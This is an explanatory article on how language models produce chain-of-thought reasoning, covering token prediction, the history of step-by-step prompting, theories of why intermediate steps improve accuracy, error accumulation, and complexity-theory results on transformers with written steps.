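# Chain-of-thought reasoning: how language models solve tasks by predicting intermediate steps

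## What is a chain of thought, and how does a language model produce one?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer, such as the subtotals of a sum or the cases of a proof. Language models are computer programs that predict how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When a model writes intermediate steps before answering, it predicts the answer from the question and those steps together, instead of from the question alone. It then answers correctly far more often on many problems, especially in mathematics. Researchers first got models to write such steps through special training data and prompts. Companies now train their main models to write them without being asked and call the result "reasoning" or "thinking", though researchers disagree about whether those words fit.

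### Tokens, context and the forward pass

A language model produces a chain of thought the same way it produces any other text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A short common word is usually one token, while a rare word or a long number may take several. The context is all the text available to the model at a given moment: the user's question, any instructions, and whatever the model has written so far.

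The model's network turns each token of the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. It then outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. One run from input to output, called a forward pass, gives the probabilities for one next token.

Those probabilities come from training. The network predicts each next token in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next tokens slightly more probable. A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, so a "6B" model has six billion.

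To produce text, software picks a token using the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random but favours likelier tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding. The software then appends the chosen token to the context and runs the network again, so a reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes.

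Only the text changes from one pass to the next. The model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, and it has no separate memory. Software usually stores the numbers it has computed for earlier tokens to save time, but recomputing them from the text would give the same result. So a chain of thought can affect the answer only by being in the context when the model predicts the answer. Making a prediction depend on text already in the context is called conditioning. A model conditions on its own earlier output in the same way it conditions on the question.

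### One problem, two routes

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows two model outputs for this problem. When the model answers directly, it gives 27, which is wrong. With a chain of thought, it subtracts 20 from 23 to get 3, then adds 6 to get the correct answer, 9.

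The table shows both routes at the points where a number has to come next. The probabilities are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and each number counts as one token.

| Route | What the context holds after the question | Candidates for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | "The answer is" | 27 (0.35), 9 (0.30), 29 (0.15), others (0.20) |
| Chain of thought, first step | "23 − 20 =" | 3 (0.97), others (0.03) |
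| Chain of thought, second step | "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 =" | 9 (0.98), others (0.02) |
| Chain of thought, answer | "23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is" | 9 (0.99), others (0.01) |

To answer directly, the model has to read the problem, work out which operations it requires, carry them out, and give the correct number the highest probability, all in a single forward pass. With these probabilities, greedy decoding outputs 27. With a chain of thought, the model instead makes a series of easier predictions. Expressions like "23 − 20 =" are common in school books and web pages, and the correct number nearly always follows them. By the last row, the answer is already in the context, so the model mostly just has to copy it.

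The table leaves out the words between the numbers, which the model generates by the same procedure. The model also had to predict that a subtraction comes first and that the 6 gets added, and it can get these steps wrong as easily as the arithmetic.

### Many possible chains, one written

A model that samples its tokens could write many different chains for the same question. The probability that it ends up at a particular answer is a sum over all of them:

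P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability that the model writes this chain after this question. It is the product of the probabilities of each token in the chain, given the question and all earlier tokens in the chain. The second factor is the probability of the answer given the question and the chain.

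Any particular wording is improbable. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each come to about 0.015 together. But a great many wordings express the same steps, so it helps to group them. For the apples, again with illustrative numbers:

| Chains in which the model | Probability of such a chain | Probability of "9" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| gets both steps right | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.8415 |
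| writes 23 − 20 = 4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0010 |
| leaves out the lunch and writes 23 + 6 = 29 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0010 |

The products add up to about 0.84, which is the probability of "9" when the model writes a chain first. The probability of "9" as a direct answer was 0.30 in the earlier table. It differs because it comes from a forward pass over a different context, and nothing in the training procedure forces the two probabilities to be equal.

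There are far too many chains to compute this sum in practice. A single run samples one chain, and the answer depends on that chain. If the run happens to produce "23 − 20 = 4", the most probable continuation leads to 10, even if the full sum strongly favours 9. Greedy decoding also follows one chain, which may not be the most probable one overall, because it picks the most probable next token at each step without considering later ones. Sampling many chains and counting how often each answer appears gives an estimate of the sum, but takes many times the computation.

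Once a step is in the context, the model continues from it, whether it is right or wrong. Wei and colleagues give clear examples from PaLM, a Google model that came in several sizes. In one problem, the model has to work out how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The version with 62 billion parameters multiplied 4 by 6, wrote that this makes 24 pieces, and then answered 24, which was the natural continuation of what it had written. The version with 540 billion parameters converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

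In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) argued that generating text token by token has a basic weakness, because the model has no mechanism for correcting its own errors and a solution that goes off course soon becomes unrecoverable. That was a fair description of models in 2021, but later models often write that an earlier line was mistaken and start again. This reduces the problem, though the mechanism is the same: the model makes the correction by generating more text, and the faulty line usually stays in the context.

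If the second factor in the formula has the same value for every chain, the answer does not depend on the steps, however sensible they look. So a correct answer after a correct chain is only weak evidence that the chain produced the answer. To test whether it did, researchers have to change or move the chain and see what happens to the answer.

### From algebra rationales to "Let's think step by step"

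The idea of putting an explanation before the answer is older than today's large models. For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a rationale, meaning a worked solution in words and formulas. A program that solves such a problem can be arbitrarily complicated and is very hard to find from questions and answers alone, so they used rationales to supply the stages in between. Their system generated small instructions that, when executed, wrote out the rationale and then chose an option from A to E. Standard models of the time did no better than chance on these problems, and the new system doubled the baseline's accuracy. The team contrasted its approach with most earlier work on explanation, in which a model described its decision after making it. In their system, the rationale was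 a "latent variable that gives rise to the answer", which is the role the chain plays in the formula above.

Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI applied this to large pretrained models. They paid people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in ordinary language. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the set became a standard test in the field. The team then fine-tuned models on GSM8K, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. A 6B model fine-tuned to write out its solution got 20.6% of the test problems right, while a model of the same size fine-tuned to give only the final answer got 5.2%.

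The 15-point drop probably overstates the effect of the written steps alone. The models that wrote solutions could also mark a calculation in the text, and a calculator would fill in the result. A model that outputs only the final number has nowhere to mark a calculation, so some of the drop may come from losing the calculator.

Later in 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write the intermediate results of algorithms into a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and finally 86. The researchers thought models struggled to answer directly partly because the amount of computation in one forward pass is fixed. Models trained on sums of up to eight digits failed completely on nine and ten digits without a scratchpad, but with one, larger models did better than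 smaller ones on these longer sums.

The team also tested fine-tuned models on polynomials, where accuracy was 31.8% with direct prediction and 50.7% with a scratchpad, and on predicting the output of short synthetic Python programs, where it was 20% and 41.5%. On programs written by people, with only 374 tasks to train on, the scratchpad did worse, reaching 5% against 10% for direct prediction. The scratchpad's results improved significantly once the team added training examples built from programs that the model itself had generated, which suggests that a model can lack the skill of writing useful steps.

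Most of these results came from training on examples with the steps written out. Nye and colleagues also tried few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question. The model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. With four examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters got 8.8% of the polynomials right when answering directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. Wei and colleagues based their method on few-shot prompts and applied it to word problems and commonsense questions, with the steps in ordinary language. For nearly all their arithmetic tests, they used the same eight handwritten examples, each with a question, a few sentences of working and the answer. They compared the results with those from prompts whose examples gave only the answers. They introduced the name "chain of thought" partly because they wanted a term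 for text that comes before the answer, since solutions and explanations typically come after it.

PaLM, the largest model tested, with 540 billion parameters, scored 17.9% on GSM8K with direct answers and 56.9% with a chain of thought, a gain of 39 percentage points, according to the comparison in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with a chain of thought. They wrote fluent but illogical chains and then conditioned their answers on them.

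Wei and colleagues also ran three ablations, experiments that keep one feature of a method and remove the rest, to find out where the gain came from. They used PaLM 540B and LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters.

- **Equation only.** The model wrote a mathematical equation before the answer, with no words. This helped on problems of one or two steps and did little for GSM8K. In one example Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second. LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, mixing up the 20 minutes with the points. (The expression happens to equal 9, the right answer, so the model got the arithmetic wrong as well.) With sentences it worked out 5 points for the second half and then 9 in total.
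- **Dots only.** The model wrote a row of dots, as many as the equation had characters, and then the answer. Accuracy stayed about where it was for direct answers. The extra tokens alone did not produce the gain, at least in models that nobody had trained to make use of dots. The test is a little less strict than it looks, because the dots matched the length of the equation and a full chain is usually longer.
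- **Reasoning after the answer.** The examples contained the same chains, placed after the answers, so the model answered first and explained later. Accuracy was again about the same as for direct answers.

The last of these is the most informative about conditioning. The worked examples still contained all the working, and the model still wrote its own, but it predicted the answer before writing any steps for the problem, and the gain disappeared. If the examples helped only by bringing relevant knowledge to the fore or signalling that the task calls for care, we would expect them to help here too. It is hard to see why the order would matter so much unless the model was making some use of the steps it had written.

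Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples too. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the answer and let the model continue. Their procedure has two stages, which makes it especially easy to see how text is fed back into the model. The model first writes its steps. The researchers then combine the question, the steps and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" into a second prompt, which the model completes. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K.

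Some of the starting scores depended on the wording of the prompt. With the plainer cue "The answer is", the direct score on MultiArith was 22.7%, which makes the gain only slightly smaller. Eight worked examples scored higher than the single sentence, at 93.0% on the same problems. But one fixed sentence with no information about the task had produced most of the improvement, so the model must already have been able to write usable steps. Its training text contains many worked solutions, and the sentence makes a worked solution the likely continuation.

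### Written steps as the default in 2026

Users rarely need the sentence today because reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a chain of thought without being asked. Their developers trained them to do this, usually by rewarding chains that end in correct answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes this as automating the 2022 prompting trick, with the model generating the extra text and feeding it back to itself.

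On the newest models, the steps have become hard to avoid. OpenAI tells developers that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that sets the reasoning effort to "none". According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting turns this reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2 either, though the model may skip the steps when a request is simple. OpenAI says a chain can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. The customer pays for all of these tokens, and they take up room in the context.

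Customers pay for these tokens but cannot read them. Anthropic returns at most a summary, written by a different model. It gives a sample request for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Much like the scratchpads of 2021, the summary has three lines of division with remainder, each using the remainder from the line before, and then the result, 21. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also keep their raw chains private. Outside researchers who want to study complete chains therefore mostly use models whose parameters are public.

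The change has also made it harder to obtain a direct answer, which is needed to measure any gain from chain of thought. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, distinguish two ways of getting one. An evaluator can request it by telling the model to give only the final answer, or force it by writing the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cutting the model off after 16 tokens. Requests often fail. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, still gave long replies to 76% of the GSM8K questions when its reasoning mode was off and it was told to give only the answer. In a sample of 80 of its long replies to mathematics questions, every one contained a step of reasoning.

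## Why can several small predictions be more accurate than one large one?

Intermediate steps can improve a model's answer even though they add no new information about the world. One reason is that some problems need more operations in sequence than one forward pass can carry out. Steps can also help on problems that a single pass could solve in principle, because training text teaches a model some predictions much better than others. A chain of thought lets the model use several well-learned predictions to reach an answer it would predict less reliably in one step.

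### Facts that rarely appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" to illustrate why intermediate steps can help. Wikipedia's pages on countries name their capitals, and its pages on cities describe the climate, but a page on a country rarely describes the climate of its capital. A model trained on these pages has good evidence for each fact but little that directly connects France to the climate of its capital. If it first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it then only has to predict the climate of Paris, which the training text covers well.

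The team calls training data "local" when each sample covers a few closely related things and the samples overlap. Suppose a model has often seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A influences C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. A model that first writes a value for B and then predicts C from it uses the two probabilities on the right, which it has learned well. Prystawski and colleagues call the resulting advantage over direct prediction the reasoning gap.

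They proved that the gap exists in a simple case where each variable in a chain depends only on the one before it, and the training data show only neighbouring pairs.

1. The training objective rewards fitting the data, but also pulls every prediction towards the uniform distribution, in which all values are equally likely. For neighbouring variables, the best model is therefore a mixture of the true probabilities and the uniform distribution.
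2. Variables that are not neighbours never appear together, so only the pull towards uniformity applies to them. Asked directly, the best model treats all values as equally likely.
3. If the model goes through the variables in between, each link mixes in a little more of the uniform distribution. The result is still a mixture, with some weight λ between 0 and 1 on the true probability.
4. The direct estimate misses the truth by the whole distance between the true probability and the uniform one. The estimate through the chain misses it by only a fraction 1 − λ of that distance.

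For example, take three yes/no variables, A, B and C, where B matches A with probability 0.9 and C matches B with probability 0.9. If A is "yes", C is "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose the model's estimate for each link is 80% the true probability and 20% a uniform guess, so it estimates 0.82 for each link instead of 0.9. Going through B, it estimates the probability that C is "yes" as 0.82² + 0.18², or about 0.70. Its direct estimate is 0.5, which is further from the true value of 0.82. The weight λ is 0.64 here and shrinks with every further link, so the advantage of using intermediate steps shrinks on long chains but never becomes a disadvantage.

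The proof also needs a symmetry condition, that the true probabilities of moving from one value to another add up to one in both directions. In the team's experiments, real networks fell back on how often each value occurs overall rather than on the uniform distribution, which the theorem does not explain.

Prystawski and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on text generated from artificial networks, each with 100 yes/no variables and 100 random links between them. The text consisted of a million short lists of values such as "X42=1". The researchers picked 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly linked, and kept the two members of each pair out of the same list. They then had the model predict one member from the other, either directly or after generating values for other variables.

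| What each training list contained | Effect of generating other variables first |
|---|---|
| Variables close together in the network | Much more accurate than direct prediction |
| Nearly all variables | Little or no advantage |
| Variables close together in a different, unrelated network | No reliable advantage, because the model had not learned usable links |

In the first condition, the model performed almost equally well whether it or the researchers chose the intermediate variables. Irrelevant variables did not help, so the benefit did not come from having more text before the answer. When two variables appeared together in training, the model predicted one from the other almost perfectly without any steps. The model also needed less training data when it used steps. With steps, it performed as well after about 200 million tokens of local data as direct prediction did after about 650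 million tokens of complete lists with no pairs held out.

The team averaged each estimate over ten generated chains, whereas in ordinary use a question gets only one. With only one or two chains, the estimates were worse than direct ones because the randomly drawn intermediate values added noise. The noise does little harm when the intermediate step has one nearly certain value, as with the capital of France, but it can matter when several values are plausible.

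### Known facts that large models fail to combine

Much larger models have the same weakness when they have to answer directly. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, three large models with public parameters, on chains of facts from Wikidata, an online database. With reasoning switched off, the models combined two facts from memory only 37–64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time, though they could recall each fact separately. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions about artificial people, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The models could name the friend and, separately, give the friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely combined the two for people who had been left out of the multi-step training questions.

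More training helps models combine facts without writing steps, but slowly. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to do this if they get a lot of training data. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model recalled single birth years at least 99% of the time. When they had to find the year through another person, only the largest models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, reached about 50%. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text preceded the question.

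*ImplicitHop* also reports a result that the locality explanation does not predict. When the researchers put the facts in the prompt under invented names, the models combined up to three facts without written steps at least 94% of the time, though they cannot have seen those names together in training. So a direct answer can succeed even when the training data never mentions the names together. Part of the difficulty seems to be retrieving one fact from memory and then using it to retrieve another within the same pass. Writing down the first fact would help with that too, since it puts the fact in the context.

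Writing out intermediate steps does not always make models generalise reliably. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) trained models on two-step questions while keeping some facts out of the first or second position. Without a chain of thought, the models never generalised to questions that used a fact in a position where they had not seen it. They did so inconsistently with a chain of thought, possibly because they had learned that certain names do not belong in certain positions.

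### One choice among many, or several among a few

Steps can also make a prediction easier by reducing the number of options. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering a question as choosing one of m possible answers. They argue that the error rate grows in proportion to

m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d)

where D is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs vary.

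Having more possible answers increases the model's error in two ways, and each contributes a factor of m^(1/d). First, each answer has fewer training examples, so a new question lies further from the nearest example with the same answer. Second, the regions of input space that belong to different answers lie closer together, so the model's output has to change faster between them, and the same distance from the nearest example causes a larger error.

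Now suppose the model reaches one of N answers through n smaller choices, like someone following the branches of a tree. If the choices have m₁, m₂, … mₙ options, the number of answers is the product of these numbers. The probability that at least one choice goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. Leaving out the factor that both routes share, the comparison is

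- direct answer: (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ)^(2/d)
- separate steps: at most m₁^(2/d) + m₂^(2/d) + … + mₙ^(2/d)

Splitting the task replaces a product with a sum. That is a large saving when the numbers are large, but it can be a loss when they are small. With d = 4 the exponent is one half, so each term is a square root:

| Possible answers | How the model chooses | Error term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | one choice | 100 |
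| 10,000 | two choices among 100 | 20 |
| 10,000 | four choices among 10 | 12.6 |
| 10,000 | fourteen binary choices (enough for 16,384 answers) | 19.8 |
| 16 | one choice | 4 |
| 16 | two choices among 4 | 4 |
| 16 | four binary choices | 5.7 |

The error sizes in this table are relative. If the shared factor were 0.001, the direct error for 10,000 answers would be 10%, and four choices among ten would reduce it to about 1.3%. For 16 answers, none of the splits in the table reduces the error, and four binary choices increase it.

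For a fixed number of answers, N, the sum is smallest when every choice has the same number of options, e^(d/2). Nadgir and colleagues call the number of options the degree. With d = 4, the best degree is about 7.4, and the best number of steps, (2/d) × ln N, is about 4.6 for 10,000 answers. Adding more steps than that raises the error, which is consistent with some experiments in which long chains did worse.

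These results depend heavily on d. With d = 20, the direct term for 10,000 answers is 2.5, while four choices among ten give 5.0, so the split that cut the error by a factor of eight in the earlier example doubles it here. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the dimension and the degree are hard to measure on real tasks. Until they can be measured, the theory explains why a best length might exist but can't be used to calculate it for a given problem.

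The comparison also rests on an assumption that favours steps. The derivation gives an upper limit on the error of each route, but Nadgir and colleagues treat the direct error as equal to its limit, while the step-by-step error only has to stay below its own. If direct prediction does much better than its limit, the calculated gain can vanish. They also assume that each question has one correct answer, that the model learns every step from equally many examples with the same d, and that it already knows which next steps are plausible. This last assumption removes much of the difficulty of a hard problem.

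Their experiments support parts of the theory. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and varied the number of classes by merging or splitting categories. The error rose with the number of classes when the groups made sense, such as kinds of animals, and stayed about flat when the groups were random. If that carries over to text, a model gains nothing from intermediate choices that don't match real patterns in its inputs. The fitted curve implies a dimension of about 6.5, which they consider close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5, though it lies outside that range.

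In small language models trained on artificial logic problems, the error was lowest when every step had the same number of options, as the theory predicts. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, was on average much less uncertain about each next token along written solutions than when it had to give the answer at once. This is weaker evidence, because a written solution contains many words that are easy to predict and have little to do with solving the problem.

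### Do errors pile up along the chain?

Each additional step adds a chance of error. If each step independently has a 99% chance of being right, and a single mistake ruins the answer, a chain of 100 steps is right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and a chain of 1,000 steps with probability 0.004%. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace this argument to Yann LeCun and to Nouha Dziri and colleagues, who made it in 2023. Some have used it to predict a hard limit on what language models can do.

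The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions are disputed. One is that later tokens cannot undo an earlier error, which *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states explicitly in its version of the argument. In practice, they often can. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into the reasoning of models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. All of the models recovered in some cases, including those without special training for it, sometimes with a remark like "Wait a minute". But the errors still meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

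Even imperfect correction makes long chains of steps much more accurate. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the effective error rate is 0.1% per step, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

The other assumption is that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. Arbuzov and colleagues object that most tokens are easy to predict from nearby text, and only about 5–10% depend on distant context. They give these key tokens a separate error rate and hypothesize that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If so, accuracy falls much more slowly than the simple formula implies. But the measurement they cite is the share of key tokens, about 9%. If that share stays the same in longer texts, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and accuracy still declines exponentially, though more slowly than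 in the simple formula. They describe their model as a synthesis of other findings, and nobody has yet measured all its quantities together on one benchmark.

Dependence between errors can also reduce accuracy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of common words, each assigned a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

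The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier outputs with outputs containing a chosen share of mistakes. When histories were the same length, the model made more mistakes after those that contained more. Larger models were affected at least as much, probably because a model conditions on its own mistakes as it does on any other text. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that errors on repetitive tasks are correlated and build up faster than they would if they were independent.

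*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for how much earlier errors could raise the failure rate of later steps. If the first step fails with probability q and earlier errors add to later ones with strength c, step t fails with a probability of about q × (1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the failure rate reaches about 7% by step 100. These values are illustrative, since the paper does not fit the formula to data.

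In the tests by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning models largely avoided this problem, as their past mistakes did not make new ones more likely. The tests also give a fairer comparison than the one with a perfect chain, because a model answering directly has to carry out the same operations without writing them down. When asked to process several words in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps without a chain of thought, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 completed over 2,100. R1 also had extra training, so the written steps may not explain the whole difference.

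The independent formula also implies that small improvements in already reliable steps can make much longer chains practical. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693.

### When the steps follow the same rule

Written steps can also help a model learn more from each worked example in a prompt. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that has learned subtasks such as multiplying and subtracting, but may never have seen them in the order a new problem needs. The examples have to show it which order to use. If they contain only answers, the uncertainty about the right procedure shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, m, whereas with written steps it shrinks exponentially with m × K, where K is roughly the number of steps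 at which any two candidate procedures differ. One example with three steps that distinguish the procedures therefore reduces the uncertainty about as much as three examples without steps.

This is a useful description of the mechanism but not a guarantee about real models, because the full error bound contains a term in which the vocabulary size is raised to a power larger than the maximum text length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only ten tokens, this power is about 10^56, which is far too large for any amount of training data to offset.

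In *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, Wang, Dong and Lei (2026) study how many examples a model needs. They describe a problem as a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the previous state and a rule for moving to the next one. Answer-only examples show the first and last states, and chain-of-thought examples also show the states in between. They assume the model counts how often each outcome occurs and predicts the most frequent one.

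If all T steps follow the same rule, each worked example shows that rule T times, so for long enough chains the number of examples needed falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. This reduction disappears if every step follows a different rule, because each example then shows each rule only once. Written steps can still help even then, but Wang and colleagues construct cases where the evidence is less clear for single steps than for the whole process, so learning to answer directly may take fewer examples.

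Noise matters as well. Take a rule from their experiments that usually adds 1 to a number and otherwise subtracts 2, and apply it twice. The most frequent outcome is easy to spot when it is much more probable than the runner-up. Wang and colleagues call this difference the margin, and the number of examples needed grows with one over its square. The last column below squares the ratio of the two margins and leaves out the saving from repetition:

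| Probability of adding 1 | Margin for one step | Margin for both steps together | Extra examples needed without steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.63 | about 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 | about 3.5 times |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.07 | about 33 times |

As noise increases, the evidence in the final answers weakens much faster than the evidence in the individual steps. But with enough noise, a model that follows the most likely step each time can also get the wrong answer. If adding 1 has a probability of 0.6, it is still the most likely move at each step, but the most likely overall result is one addition and one subtraction, which leaves the number 1 lower. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that the most likely steps always lead to the most likely answer.

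Wang and colleagues tested the prediction about shared rules on language models, using artificial rules like this one, repeated additions, and questions about American geography. One geography question, for example, asked for the third-largest city in the second-largest state. Some of these questions ranked cities and states by the same criterion, either population or area, and others used one criterion for each. Written steps raised accuracy in both cases, but consistently more when the criterion was the same. These problems have only two steps, so they show the direction of the effect but not how the saving grows with longer chains.

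## What can written steps compute that a single pass cannot?

Some tasks require operations to be done in sequence, because each needs the result of the one before. The number of such operations is the task's serial depth. A forward pass can do a huge number of operations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence, and each token the model writes gives it another pass. Computer scientists have proved what these extra passes add for idealised networks, mostly as inputs grow without limit. Their proofs explain why long calculations need written steps. Only measurement can show how much a particular model can do without them, and recent models can do quite a lot.

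### How deep is one pass?

Nearly all large language models use a design called the transformer, which represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates the lists for all the tokens in the context at once. An operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a small network then transforms each list separately. Results pass from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from a higher layer back to a lower one. A longer context gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add layers.

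*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this by breaking the network's calculation into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition, and counting the operations on the longest path from input to output. Multiplying each of four inputs by its weight adds one step, since all four multiplications can happen together. Adding the four products takes two more steps, one to add them in pairs and one to add the two subtotals. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

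The calculated upper limit for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T steps, where T is the number of tokens in the context. This is 4,490 steps at the maximum context length, and doubling the context adds only 8. The limit for the largest model in the family, with 27 billion parameters, is 11,662. These are upper limits because someone might find a way to arrange the same calculation in fewer steps. Each step is a single addition or multiplication, so 4,490 of them amount to far less than 4,490 steps of reasoning.

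Writing a token gets around the limit on sequential operations in a single pass, because a token chosen from the top layer's output becomes input to the bottom layer on the next pass. In a standard transformer, a late layer's result can reach an early layer only this way. A chain of 100 tokens therefore allows about 100 times as many sequential operations as one pass. But the result has to fit into a token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the network represents each token internally with thousands of numbers.

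### Rearranging five objects

In one task, a model is given five objects in a row, A B C D E, and a list of instructions that each rearrange the row, and it must give the final order.

| Instruction | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and the third | C B A D E |
| Move the last to the front | E C B A D |
| Swap the second and the fifth | E D B A C |
| Reverse the row | C A B D E |

If a model writes down the order of five objects after each instruction to rearrange them, it only has to apply one instruction to one order at each step, so later steps are no harder than earlier ones. Five objects have 120 possible orders and can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a lookup table with 14,400 entries covers every possible step.

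A model that answers directly has to do all of this within one pass, but it does not need a layer for every instruction. Two rearrangements in a row amount to a single rearrangement, so the network could combine instructions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs until one is left. A list of 1,024 instructions takes ten such rounds. Because the number of rounds grows with the list while the number of layers is fixed, a long enough list will need more layers than the network has.

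Some similar problems have a shortcut. Whether a light is on after 1,000 presses of its switch depends only on whether the number of presses is odd, so a network can count the presses and ignore their order. The rearrangement problem with up to four objects also has shortcuts that keep the number of rounds from growing. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem with five objects is as hard as any problem that circuits of slowly growing depth can solve. A shortcut for five objects would therefore give shortcuts for all of those problems, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

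The example also shows how little this restricts real models. If each round took two layers, a 40-layer network could do 20 rounds, enough for a list of about a million instructions. Such a network has more than enough layers for a list of 50, so if it fails on one, it has not learned to use them this way.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources they need as the input gets longer. Two of these groups, or classes, matter most here.

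TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. The number of components may grow only polynomially with the input length n, such as n² or n³, and each component may count how many of its inputs are on. Multiplying two numbers and sorting a list are in TC0. The larger class P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if those steps must happen in order.

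Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in the complexity class TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they worked out what it can solve if it first writes a given number of tokens.

| Tokens written first, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
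| In proportion to log n | At most the problems a program can solve with very little memory, a class close to TC0 |
| In proportion to n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five objects |
| In proportion to n² | Whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

A few tokens therefore add very little. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where a logarithmic number of them would help.

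Their proof for n tokens works like the table of rearrangements. On each pass, the model needs the current state, which is the token it has just written, and the next instruction. To find the instruction, it counts the states it has written and looks up the instruction with that number. It then writes the new state. Attention computes averages, so the counts come out as fractions with different denominators. Much of the technical work is rescaling them so that equal counts match. The procedure takes n + 1 tokens, including one for the answer.

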